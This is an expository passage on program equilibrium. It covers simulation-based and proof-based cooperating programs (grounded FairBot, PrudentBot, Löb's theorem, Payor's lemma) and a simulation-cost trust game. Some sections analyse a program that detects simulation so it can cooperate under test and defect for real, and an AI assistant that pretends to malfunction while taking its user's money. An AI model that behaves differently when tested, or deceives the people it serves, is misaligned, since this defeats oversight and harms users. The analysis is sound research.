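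The players could create a shared sequence themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player put a random string of bits, called a seed, in its program. The programs combine all the seeds and use the result to generate a sequence that looks random. As long as one player chooses its seed at random, no other player can influence the combined seed through its own choice. However, a finite seed can produce only finitely many sequences, so there is a greatest possible depth. A program that recognised this depth would know that nobody could be simulating it and could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that, with long seeds, finding this depth would take too much computation to be worthwhile, but they leave this for future work.

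DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) gave an earlier solution in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, a paper on players with private information. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, a shared device detects how deeply nested each program is and signals all programs at the same depth either to stop or to continue. This requires less of the programs, but it assumes they can read each other's probabilities of making each move instead of seeing one move at a time.

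### The pirates' problem

Without a shared sequence, each program can still run all the programs on its own private sequence. The programs halt just as reliably, and memoisation helps just as much. But each program now simulates a different game. A defection may occur in one simulation and not in another, and neither simulation shows whether it will occur in the real game.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the drawback of this with a story about three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer, with these results.

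- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If anyone defects and fewer than two hire lawyers, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each. Everyone else gets nothing.
- If nobody defects and one pirate hires a lawyer, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.
- If two or more hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the remaining pirate does.

Pirates 1 and 2 can each get 14 by defecting unless both of the others hire lawyers. The other two can also punish pirate 3 by both defecting, which leaves it with nothing. Hiring two lawyers punishes any of the three, and a shared sequence lets the two punishing pirates hire them at the same time. Suppose they do so whenever the simulated history contains a defection, and ε is 0.1. A pirate who always defects gets 14 when the depth is 0, which happens a tenth of the time, and 9 otherwise. The average is 9.5, less than the 10 from cooperating.

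If the programs don't share a random sequence, pirate 1 can defect three quarters of the time and avoid adequate punishment. Its program defects if the random number just after the stopping point is below 0.75. When pirate 2's program simulates pirate 1, every simulation uses the same number in this position, because shortening the sequence never removes it. The simulated pirate 1 therefore defects in all the simulations or in none, so running more of them doesn't help pirate 2. Pirates 2 and 3 each detect the plan with a probability of at most three quarters, independently of each other and of whether pirate 1 actually defects.

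The table gives pirate 1's average payoff if the others punish it whenever they detect a defection.

| Punishment | When pirate 1 defects | When pirate 1 cooperates | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The others defect** | 14 | 0.63 | 10.66 |
| **The others hire lawyers** | 11.19 | 9.44 | 10.75 |

Both totals are above 10, and Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two punishments does no better. In the second row, both pirates hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The rest of the time, at most one does, and a single lawyer cannot stop a defector.

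They also prove that no other simulation-based program could solve the problem. The proof covers programs that use their counterparts only by running them and that don't run forever as a punishment. Each such program has a maximum nesting depth, which depends on its random numbers. Any simulation inside pirate 2's program has a smaller depth than the program itself. So if pirate 1 defects only at depth $d$ or more, pirate 2 can detect this only at depth $d+1$ or more.

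1. Let $d$ be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches at least three quarters of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects whenever its depth is $d$ or more.
2. The others can't deter this by defecting, because pirate 1 still gets 14 at least three quarters of the time, for an average of at least 10.5. They have to hire lawyers.
3. Even if pirate 3 always does so, pirate 2 must also do so with some probability $x$. Pirate 1 gains 4 when it defects and pirate 2 has no lawyer, and loses 1 when pirate 2 has one. To make the plan unprofitable, $4 \times \tfrac34 \times (1-x)$ must be no more than $x$, so $x$ must be at least three quarters.
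4. Pirate 2 must therefore reach depth $d+1$ at least three quarters of the time.
5. Now suppose pirate 2 defects whenever its depth is $d+1$ or more. By the same argument, pirate 1 must reach depth $d+2$ at least three quarters of the time. But $d$ was the greatest depth it reached that often, so this is a contradiction.

Each pirate would have to look deeper than the other, much as programs A and B would each have had to take more steps than the other. Programs that compare texts avoid this problem, and Tennenholtz's construction sustains full cooperation among the pirates without shared random numbers.

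### What private randomness still allows

The pirates' game is difficult because the punishment works only if two players carry it out at the same time. Coordination doesn't matter in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove that programs with private sequences can again reach every achievable outcome that gives each player more than their minimax value.

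In the game with targeted punishment, player 1 can see who defected first because the new programs simulate a whole history. If player 2 defects, it gains 5. Player 1 then takes 3 from player 2, and player 3 defects, so player 2 loses another 3. Players 1 and 3 each detect the defection with a probability of at least 1 − ε, so player 2's average loss is at least $6(1-\varepsilon)$. This is more than the gain if ε is below one sixth.

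The longer history also helps in two-player games. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can either keep it or send it to player 2. Sending the money doubles it to $6, and player 2 can then return $4 and keep $2, or return $2 and keep $4. Programs with private sequences can sustain an equilibrium in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 makes each choice about half the time. The original grounded programs can't, because a single simulated move is weak evidence of whether player 2 is keeping to these odds.

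Some outcomes require a different design. In a second version of this game, player 2 can return $4 or keep the whole $6. Programs that all use the grounded design can't sustain an equilibrium in which player 1 always sends the money and player 2 always returns $4, but two simpler programs can. Player 2 submits a program that always returns $4, and player 1 submits one that simulates player 2 twice and sends the money only if both simulations return $4.

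A single simulation would not deter player 2 from sometimes keeping everything. If player 2 did so a quarter of the time, it would average $3 whenever it received the money. With one simulation, it would receive the money three quarters of the time and average $2.25, which is more than the $2 it gets by being fair. With two, it would receive the money 9/16 of the time and average about $1.69. Player 1 can safely run several simulations because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes simulation can reach when programs can use different designs.

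### Long runs

Filan objected that grounded programs waste computation. With a small ε, two FairBots call each other many times just to pass along the same move. Oesterheld agreed, but said that a clever compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, could avoid most of the work. Since nothing happens until the ε chance comes up, the compiler could draw the depth of the chain at random and skip the calls. For two FairBots, it wouldn't need to run anything, because a chain of copying that starts with "cooperate" must end with "cooperate".

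Oesterheld had in mind a few specific shortcuts like those compilers already use, not a general search for proofs. These shortcuts would work well for short programs with a familiar structure. If the other program were a large neural network, a compiler would probably find no such shortcut, and each run could take a long time.

The average of $1/\varepsilon$ runs also assumes that a program runs as fast inside a simulation as outside it. This is true if the simulator calls the counterpart's code directly. If each level has to interpret the next one, and this doubles the running time at each level, the average running time is infinite even with two players, because the chance of reaching each level falls by only 10 per cent. With ε = 0.6, the average would be finite, because the chance of reaching the next level would be 0.4 and twice that is below 1.

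### Opponents that do not halt

Grounding ends the regress, but it can't stop an opponent that loops forever on its own. A FairBot facing such a program halts only if it happens to cooperate without simulating. Cooper and colleagues show that one unfamiliar program can play among their grounded programs without causing this problem if it doesn't simulate itself, runs the others only finitely many times, and halts whenever its simulations do.

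For programs that don't meet such conditions, the rules of the game have to specify the outcome. Oesterheld allows the rules to treat failure to halt as a default move, such as defection. In a real tournament, the organizers can't always determine whether a program will finish, so they have to use a time limit.

Time limits can stop programs from cooperating when they otherwise would. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second and copies its move, or defects if no move arrives in time. Suppose one second is enough for 20 runs of a FairBot. With ε = 0.1, BudgetBot runs out of time in about 12 per cent of games and defects against a program that would have cooperated. With ε = 0.3, this happens in less than 0.1 per cent of games, but a constant defector would get 1.9 from the FairBot instead of 1.3.

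A reply to the post suggests giving each program an allowance of computing steps, known as gas, and letting it pass part of the allowance to any simulation it starts. This guarantees that every program stops. But a program could tell from the amount it has left whether it is in a simulation, because only the real program would start with the full allowance. The rules would have to hide the amount or vary it at random, for the same reason that grounded programs stop at a random depth.

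### Opponents that detect simulation

The FairBot gives its opponent the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so a program whose move depends only on this input and on random numbers cannot choose to cooperate only when it is being tested. On a real computer, a program might also check the clock, the memory or the number of calls in progress. If this let it recognise a simulation, it could cooperate there and defect in the real game. The FairBot would then cooperate every time and get 0, while its opponent would get 4.

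Tests that take less computation are easier to detect. The same post describes a program that runs its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and cooperates if the opponent does. Against a FairBot, this takes only two nested calls. But an opponent can defeat the test by running whatever program it faces with an empty input. An unconditional cooperator ignores its input and cooperates, so the opponent cooperates too. The testing program tries to run the empty input and crashes, so the opponent defects in the real game. The winner of the Manifold tournament took a similar risk when it gave its opponents the code for tit for tat instead of its own.

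### Unconditional cooperators

A FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting. Filan thought this was a pity. Oesterheld replied that whether to exploit such a program depends on who wrote it and why. There is no reason to cooperate with a rock with "cooperate" written on it, but an expert in program games who submits an unconditional cooperator may be doing so as part of a larger plan.

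He described one such plan, in which the expert writes a list of programs and submits one at random. The first program always cooperates, the second cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the first, the third only with opponents that cooperate with the second, and so on. Suppose the first has a 10 per cent chance of being chosen and each later program is 0.9 times as likely as the one before. An opponent that always defects gets 4 if it meets the first program and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.3, the same as it would get against a FairBot with ε = 0.1. An opponent that defects only against the first program gains 1 when it meets that program, which happens 10 per cent of the time, but loses 3 when it meets the second, which happens 9 per cent of the time, because it cooperates while the second program defects.

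Filan pointed out that people submit naive programs to real tournaments, and Oesterheld agreed that an entrant who wants to win should exploit them. An extra line of code could make the FairBot defect against any program that never reads its opponent's code, but Oesterheld considered this a trick rather than a principled solution. The FairBot would have to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the FairBot defected. In a repeated game, a player can defect once and see what happens, but a program that moves only once can't try both cooperating and defecting.

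A program could instead test how the counterpart treats an unconditional defector, and defect if the counterpart cooperates. But the counterpart may treat a program that always defects differently from one that defects only in this case. The test is also unreliable when programs act at random. A FairBot with ε = 0.1 cooperates with a defector 10 per cent of the time, so a single test would mistake it for an unconditional cooperator that often.

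## Can an agent predict its counterpart without running it?

Programs that receive each other's source code don't have to run it. The fastest alternative is to compare the two texts. Howard's MIRROR works this way, and Barasz and colleagues call any such program a CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Comparing two texts of 10,000 characters takes about 10,000 steps, even if the programs would run for a year.

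Two CliqueBots form an equilibrium because each defects against any program whose text differs from its own. If one program has an extra space at the end of a line, the two still follow the same rule, but they defect against each other and both players get 1. Howard pointed this out, as van der Hoek and colleagues note.

The programs could ignore spaces, or accept any text on an approved list, but a list covers only the programs its author thought of. Checking whether the two programs behave alike would be more natural, but that question is undecidable, so no program can answer it in every case.

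Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore restrict players to a simpler language, in which a program is a finite decision tree whose branches carry conditions such as "if the other player cooperates". They look for coherent outcomes, in which every move satisfies the condition attached to it. A stray space no longer matters, but the method doesn't always give a single outcome. If programs A and B only copy each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent, and the method doesn't choose between them. Some sets of programs have no coherent outcome at all. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time.

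### Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their FairBot, from which the grounded FairBot takes its name, cooperates if it can prove that its counterpart cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other's. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that this mutual dependence does not lead to the same regress.

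The proofs use the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Because numbers can encode programs and proofs, statements of arithmetic can describe what a program does or whether a proof exists. Write $\vdash P$ to mean that Peano arithmetic proves P, and $\Box P$ for the statement, itself part of arithmetic, that P has a proof. Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

In words, if the axioms prove that a proof of P would make P true, then they prove P.

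Consistent axioms cannot prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for every P, although the statement seems harmless because we trust proofs. If they proved it when P is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem would give a proof of 0 = 1, and the axioms would be inconsistent. So they cannot prove even that much about their own reliability, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Löb's argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself, much as Kleene's programs contain their own text. S means "if S has a proof, then P is true".

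1. Suppose S has a proof. Anyone can check that proof line by line, and writing out the check gives a proof that S has a proof.
2. Put the two together. S states that P follows if S has a proof, and S does have one, so P has a proof too.
3. By the theorem's assumption, a proof of P makes P true. So if S has a proof, P is true.
4. But that is exactly what S states, so steps 1 to 3 have proved S.
5. Now S has a proof, and by step 3, P is true.

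Every step can be written out in Peano arithmetic, so the argument ends with a proof of P.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two FairBots cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues published his proof. Suppose different people wrote the two programs, so their texts may differ. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

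1. From the text of the programs, $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$. Each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. So if both A and B have proofs, both are true: $(\Box A \land \Box B) \to (A \land B)$.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each: $\Box(A \land B) \to (\Box A \land \Box B)$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$.
5. By Löb's theorem, $\vdash A \land B$.

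Each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates, and step 5 shows that such a proof exists. Neither program runs the other. The argument uses only one fact about each program, given in step 1, and does not require tracing the other program's search.

No program can exploit FairBot if Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. If the counterpart defects, no proof of its cooperation exists, so FairBot defects too. A player who switches from FairBot to another program therefore gets at most 3. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses the same argument to show that a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium.

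Mutual defection would have been just as consistent. The proof comes out in favour of cooperation because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation and defects by default. A program with the opposite rule would defect if it could prove that its counterpart defects, and otherwise cooperate. Two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous. The proof is the same five steps with the words "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, collect surprises of this kind, in which designs expected to cooperate defect, or the reverse. They list ten open problems and argue that even single games between such programs remain poorly understood.

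FairBots can differ from each other much more than CliqueBots can and still cooperate. They can be written in different programming languages and even use different axioms, as long as their axioms share a core strong enough for the argument. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme case in which one FairBot's axioms include the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the other's include the statement that it is inconsistent, and the two still cooperate.

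### PrudentBot

FairBot, like the grounded version, earns one point less than it could by defecting whenever it meets an unconditional cooperator. In a population of FairBots, unconditional cooperators earn 3 like everyone else, so over time they can become common by chance, and constant defectors can then exploit them. CliqueBots avoid this problem because they defect against every newcomer.

The last section ended with the idea of testing how a counterpart treats an unconditional defector, a test that random moves made unreliable. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot does it by proof. It cooperates only if it can prove two things:

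- its counterpart cooperates with PrudentBot;
- its counterpart defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

An unconditional cooperator fails the test about DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects and gets 4. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass, and in each case a version of the five-step argument leads to mutual cooperation.

The proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot needs one extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and a FairBot that found such a proof would cooperate with DefectBot.

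A program that provably cooperates with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators must take into account how its counterpart acts against a third program. Barasz and colleagues study programs that decide only by what they can prove about the counterpart's move against them. Any such program that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, because it can prove that both will cooperate with it and uses no other information about them.

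No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every counterpart, since someone can always write a counterpart that penalises it. TrollBot, another of Barasz and colleagues' examples, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot gets 1 against TrollBot, while an unconditional cooperator gets 3.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described can't be fully implemented as a program, because no procedure can determine in every case whether a statement has a proof. If its counterpart defects, FairBot could search forever. FairBot_k avoids this by checking every possible proof of up to $k$ characters and defecting if none shows that its counterpart cooperates.

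It is not obvious that the repaired version still cooperates with itself. Löb's argument moves from a proof of S to a proof that S has a proof, and the new proof may be longer than the old one. If it exceeds the limit, the argument fails. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of these lengths, published in 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, and let $\Box_{f(k)}$ mean "has a proof of at most $f(k)$ characters". If, for some $k_1$,

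$$\vdash \text{for all } k > k_1,\; \Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \to p(k),$$

then there is some $k_2$ for which

$$\vdash \text{for all } k > k_2,\; p(k).$$

The limit $f(k)$ has to grow faster than $\log k$, by enough to cover the extra length of proofs about proofs. The logarithm appears because a proof about FairBot_k has to contain the number $k$, which takes about $\log k$ digits to write. For two copies of FairBot_k, $p(k)$ is the statement that they cooperate and $f(k)$ is $k$, which grows fast enough.

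To see how the threshold arises, take an invented example in which the proof of cooperation takes $5{,}000 + 200 \log_2 k$ characters. With $k = 1{,}000$, the proof needs about 7,000 characters, so neither program finds it and both defect. With $k = 10{,}000$, it needs about 7,700, which fits, and both cooperate. Raising the limit tenfold makes the proof only about a tenth longer. Critch proves that a threshold exists but does not calculate it.

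The two programs need not be copies. Critch calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its counterpart cooperates with it. The limit on proof length increases with the length of the counterpart's code. Any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other if their limits are high enough and increase fast enough with code length. Critch presents this as an advantage over Tennenholtz's and Fortnow's equilibria, which depend on checking that two programs are equal.

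Finding the proof by checking every possible string can take too long to be practical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are $50^k$ strings of length $k$. For $k = 20$ that is about $10^{34}$, and a computer that checked $10^{18}$ strings a second would need about 300 million years. For $k = 10{,}000$ the number of strings has almost 17,000 digits. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that even the finite versions of their programs might need "intractably long computations".

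Instead of searching in alphabetical order, FairBot_k could first try a stored template of the five-step argument, filled in with its counterpart's text. Two FairBots could then finish quickly. The template would not change FairBot_k's decision, which depends only on whether a proof of the permitted length exists. When there is no proof, the template does not help, so against a counterpart that always defects, FairBot_k still has to rule out every string before it defects.

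FairBot_k could stop early if it found a proof that its counterpart defects. But then its code would no longer guarantee that it cooperates when there is a proof that the counterpart cooperates, because it might find a proof of defection first. That guarantee was step 1 of the argument, so the shortcut makes it harder for other programs to prove that FairBot_k will cooperate.

### The shorter route

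James Payor found a lemma that leads to cooperation more directly, and Critch built a theorem about groups on it in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). Let $x$ be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. The lemma is

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box(\Box x \to x) \to x, \text{ then } \vdash x.$$

Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) interprets $\Box x \to x$ as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does cooperate. On this reading, the lemma assumes that the group will cooperate if it can verify that it is trustworthy. This assumption holds if each member follows the rule "cooperate if you can prove that a proof of everyone's cooperation would be enough to make everyone cooperate". The lemma's proof has six steps.

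1. $x \to (\Box x \to x)$. If $x$ is true, it is true whether or not it has a proof.
2. $\Box x \to \Box(\Box x \to x)$. By step 1, a proof of $x$ can be turned into a proof of trustworthiness.
3. $\Box(\Box x \to x) \to x$. This is the assumption, which holds because of how the members decide.
4. $\Box x \to x$, from steps 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. $\Box(\Box x \to x)$. Step 4 has just proved this trustworthiness, so it has a proof.
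6. $x$, from steps 3 and 5. Everyone cooperates.

Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for an argument that doesn't need a sentence like S, compared with about 18 for one that has to prove Löb's theorem first. If the full formal proof were also a third as long, an exhaustive search would examine only the cube root of the number of strings, for instance $10^{10}$ instead of $10^{30}$. But Critch counted lines of an argument written for human readers, and a version for proofs of limited length existed only as a rough sketch in the comments on the post.

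The group can have any number of members. Each member makes a single search for a proof about the group as a whole, whereas three programs that each simulate both of the others start a branching tree of simulations. Three programs that each look for a proof that the other two cooperate would also succeed, though Critch notes that the argument for this involves more nesting.

If a member's axioms are consistent, it can't prove that no proof of cooperation exists. One reader worried that such a proof would be a loophole in the rule, forcing the member to cooperate for a bad reason, because a conditional statement is true whenever its first half is false. But inconsistent axioms prove everything, so a proof that some statement has no proof would also show that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms can't prove their own consistency.

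A more serious difficulty is that Löb's theorem does not carry over to uncertain beliefs, as Abram Demski argues in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025). In logic, if the axioms prove that P is true whenever it is provable, they also prove P. Probabilistic beliefs don't follow this rule, since a forecaster can be confident that her forecast of rain is accurate while thinking that rain is unlikely. Demski also finds that when agents use Löb's theorem as a general method for choosing actions, a small difference in the strength of their axioms can determine whether they cooperate, even if each is almost sure that both sets of axioms are sound. He thinks Payor's lemma may suit uncertain agents better but has not worked out a procedure for them.

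### Are arguments cheaper than simulations?

The best argument for using proof is that a proof's length does not depend on how long the counterpart runs. In the invented example with $k = 10{,}000$, a text of about 7,700 characters is enough to establish the outcome of a search that no computer could complete by brute force. The budget argument against mutual simulation does not apply, because neither program runs the other.

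This works because FairBot's text is a short rule whose consequences are easy to derive. Most programs are harder to reason about. A large neural network computes its output from billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows a short argument from those numbers to its choice in a given game. If the network is deterministic and halts, a complete record of its calculation would serve as a proof, but that record is a simulation written out in full. For a network that has 100 billion parameters, performs two operations per parameter for each word it writes and writes 1,000 words before it moves, the record would cover 200 trillion operations. FairBot_k could cooperate with this network if $k$ were large enough to allow a proof of that length, but checking the proof would take at least as much work as running the network.

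Even with simpler counterparts, the computation saved depends on the agent having a good idea of what the proof looks like, which simulation doesn't require. Checking a proof is fast, but finding one may not be. In general, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most $k$ characters is NP-complete, like the search for coherent outcomes.

Proof does not overcome the conflict of interest in matching pennies either. Alex Mennen, who ran the 2013 program tournament, considered the game in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (2017). His players submit modal agents, such as FairBot and PrudentBot, which decide only by what they can prove about their counterparts' moves. He showed that for any program or random mixture of programs one player submits, the other can find a reply that wins with probability arbitrarily close to 1. This version of the game therefore has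 no equilibrium, unlike the ordinary one.

### Provers and simulators together

Oesterheld showed in 2022 that the proof-searching programs described here cooperate with the simulating ones. This makes cooperation more robust, because a player has to choose between these methods without knowing what the other player will submit. One example is FairBot against a grounded FairBot. Let F be the statement that FairBot cooperates and G the statement that the grounded FairBot cooperates.

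1. $\Box G \to F$, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the grounded program does.
2. $F \to G$, because the grounded program either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's cooperation.
3. So $\Box G \to G$, and by Löb's theorem, $\vdash G$.
4. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. The grounded program then cooperates too.

The proof doesn't involve calculating how likely the grounded program is to do either thing, since both lead to cooperation. In practice the simulator would do much of the computation, because running FairBot means running its whole search.

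PrudentBot needs an adjustment to cooperate with a grounded program. A grounded program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot can't prove that it always defects against DefectBot. Oesterheld instead has PrudentBot accept a proof that its counterpart defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, a threshold of 0.9 leads to full cooperation. With a threshold of 0.95, PrudentBot defects, and the average payoffs fall to 1.3 for PrudentBot and 0.9 for the grounded program.

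The table shows how each program treats five counterparts. It includes CIMCIC, a program by Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its counterpart's. PrudentBot's row applies when θ is low enough.

| | Exact copy | FairBot | Grounded FairBot | Unconditional cooperator | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | cooperates | defects | defects | defects | defects |
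| **FairBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| **CIMCIC** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| **PrudentBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| **Grounded FairBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates with probability ε |

Any two of the four programs other than CliqueBot form an equilibrium if ε is above 0 and at most 2/3. Players who choose among these four therefore don't have to agree on a method in advance, which removes one of the main objections to program equilibrium. However, the result assumes no limit on proof length. Oesterheld mostly sets such limits aside, but he notes that for PrudentBot the details of the proof search matter more and raise open problems.

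### Predicting a type

All of these methods require the counterpart's exact text. An agent that lacks the text, or lacks the time or computing power to analyse it, may still know what type of agent it is facing. It can then use a coarse model, which predicts what agents of that type usually do. Level-k models of human players are an example. Because one model covers every agent of the type, the agent can store its prediction and reuse it.

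A model of the counterpart's type has a limit on its accuracy that extra computation cannot raise. If 70 per cent of the type's members cooperate and the agent can't tell which ones, predicting cooperation will be right 70 per cent of the time, however carefully the agent studies the type.

A coarse model may also predict how the counterpart treats a similar program rather than how it treats the agent itself. Barasz and colleagues' JustBot cooperates with a counterpart if it can prove that the counterpart cooperates with FairBot. Using FairBot as a stand-in for JustBot is safe against modal agents, since none of them treats the two differently, but it fails against a program that compares texts and cooperates only with that exact FairBot. JustBot correctly proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates and gets 0, while the program defects and gets 4.

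Other agents can exploit this deliberately. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the agents that look like FairBots really are FairBots, and the rest are imitators that always defect. An agent that cooperates with everything that looks like a FairBot, and whose cooperation the real FairBots can prove, averages $3p$. It would get 1 by always defecting, so cooperating is better as long as $p$ is above one third. But each imitator gets 4 from the agent, while each real FairBot gets only 3. If more successful programs become more common, imitators will spread until $p$ falls to one third, where cooperating is no better than defecting.

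The same weakness affects honest members of a type. A player who switches to defection loses the cooperation of a counterpart that predicts it individually, but barely changes the prediction of one that predicts only its type, so it can get a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If many members do this, the type's record gets worse, and the counterpart eventually defects against all of them, including those that would have cooperated.

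## When is it worth paying to simulate?

Running an exact copy of a counterpart gives a better prediction than a coarse model of its type, but takes more computation. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how the counterpart behaves, which may depend on whether it expects to be simulated. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models this problem as a game. One player, the simulator, can either choose a move directly or pay a fixed cost *c* to learn exactly what the other player will do and then play the best response. The other player cannot simulate, and must choose its move without knowing whether the simulator will pay.

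### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in an account that earns no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed it to defect by pretending to malfunction while it takes the whole $150,000. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

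| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 25 − *c*, 25 | −*c*, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice and Bobble can't do business. Bobble gains by defecting whenever Alice trusts it, and Alice is willing to trust it only if the chance of defection is at most 20 per cent. In every equilibrium Bobble defects at least that often, Alice walks out, and both get nothing.

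Bobble then shares part of the assistant's source code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and see what it will do. If Alice always did this, Bobble would always cooperate. But Alice could then save $7,000 by trusting Bobble blindly, and if she did, Bobble would defect. So in an equilibrium where they do business, both have to randomise.

Let $q$ be the probability that Bobble defects and $s$ the probability that Alice simulates instead of trusting blindly. Alice is willing to randomise only if both options pay her the same:

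$$25(1-q) - 100q = 25(1-q) - c, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{c}{100}.$$

Bobble gets 25 if it cooperates, whether or not Alice simulates. If it defects, it gets 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates. It is willing to randomise only if

$$25 = 150(1-s), \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{5}{6}.$$

When simulating costs $7,000, Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts Bobble without simulating with probability 1/6. Bobble averages $25,000. Alice averages $16,250, which is 25 − 1.25*c* in thousands of dollars, where *c* is the cost of simulating in thousands.

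If they had cooperated reliably, they would have earned $50,000 in total, $8,750 more than they do. On average, $5,833 of the difference goes to the programmer. They lose the other $2,917 because Alice sometimes simulates the assistant, finds that it would defect, and walks out.

Alice's average payoff falls as the price *c* rises, and reaches zero at $20,000. Above that price she does better to walk out, so the equilibrium disappears. Kovařík and colleagues' chart of equilibria ends at the same point, where Bobble cooperates 80 per cent of the time and Alice's payoff is zero.

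Simulation at a price below $20,000 makes a good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the old outcome can still occur. At a price of $7,000, for example, if Bobble cooperates no more than 28 per cent of the time, Alice expects to lose money by simulating, so she walks out without doing it.

### What the information is worth

The value of information is the difference between what the simulator could earn by knowing the other player's move in advance and the most it could earn without knowing. If the other player makes move $b$ with probability $\pi(b)$, and $u(a,b)$ is the simulator's payoff from replying with $a$, the value is

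$$\text{VoI}(\pi) = \sum_b \pi(b)\,\max_a u(a,b) \;-\; \max_a \sum_b \pi(b)\,u(a,b).$$

In the trust game the information is worth $100q$ when $q$ is at most 20 per cent, because it saves Alice from losing 100 whenever Bobble defects. When $q$ is higher, Alice would walk out without it, so it is worth the $25(1-q)$ she can earn by knowing when to stay. The value is highest when $q$ is 20 per cent, where it is 20, so the limit is $20,000 whatever Bobble does. If Bobble always cooperated or always defected, the information would be worth nothing.

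Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium where the simulator simulates only part of the time, the value of the information equals its price. The simulator would always buy information worth more than its price and never buy information worth less. Alice therefore averages $16,250 whether she simulates or trusts blindly. She does better than she would by walking out only because Bobble behaves better when she might simulate.

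One might expect Alice to simulate more often when it costs less, but she doesn't.

| Price | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$1,000** | 5/6 of the time | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| **$7,000** | 5/6 of the time | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| **$14,000** | 5/6 of the time | 14% | $7,500 | $25,000 |
| **$21,000** | never | at least 20% | 0 | 0 |

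Alice has to simulate just often enough to make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The price of simulating doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs, so it doesn't change how often she simulates. Her rate does depend on how much Bobble can gain by defecting. If that were only $50,000, she would simulate half the time. A lower price makes Bobble cooperate more often, because the value of the information has to fall to match the price.

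The same pattern holds in every game of this kind. Between consecutive breakpoint prices, the simulator can keep the same strategy while the other player's changes in proportion to the price. The number of breakpoints is finite, though some games where each player has $n$ moves have at least $2^n$ of them. If the price is negative, meaning the simulator is paid to simulate, it always does so, and the other player is in effect announcing its move first.

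Kovařík and colleagues generalize this last case to a class of trust games in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to a single move and let the simulator respond. They prove that, except in trust games with certain payoff ties, a low enough simulation cost always creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game. For games in general, determining whether simulation helps is co-NP-hard, which means that every known method can take exponential time. But when the payoffs have no special pattern and simulation costs little, one can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

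### Why an agent may want to be easy to simulate

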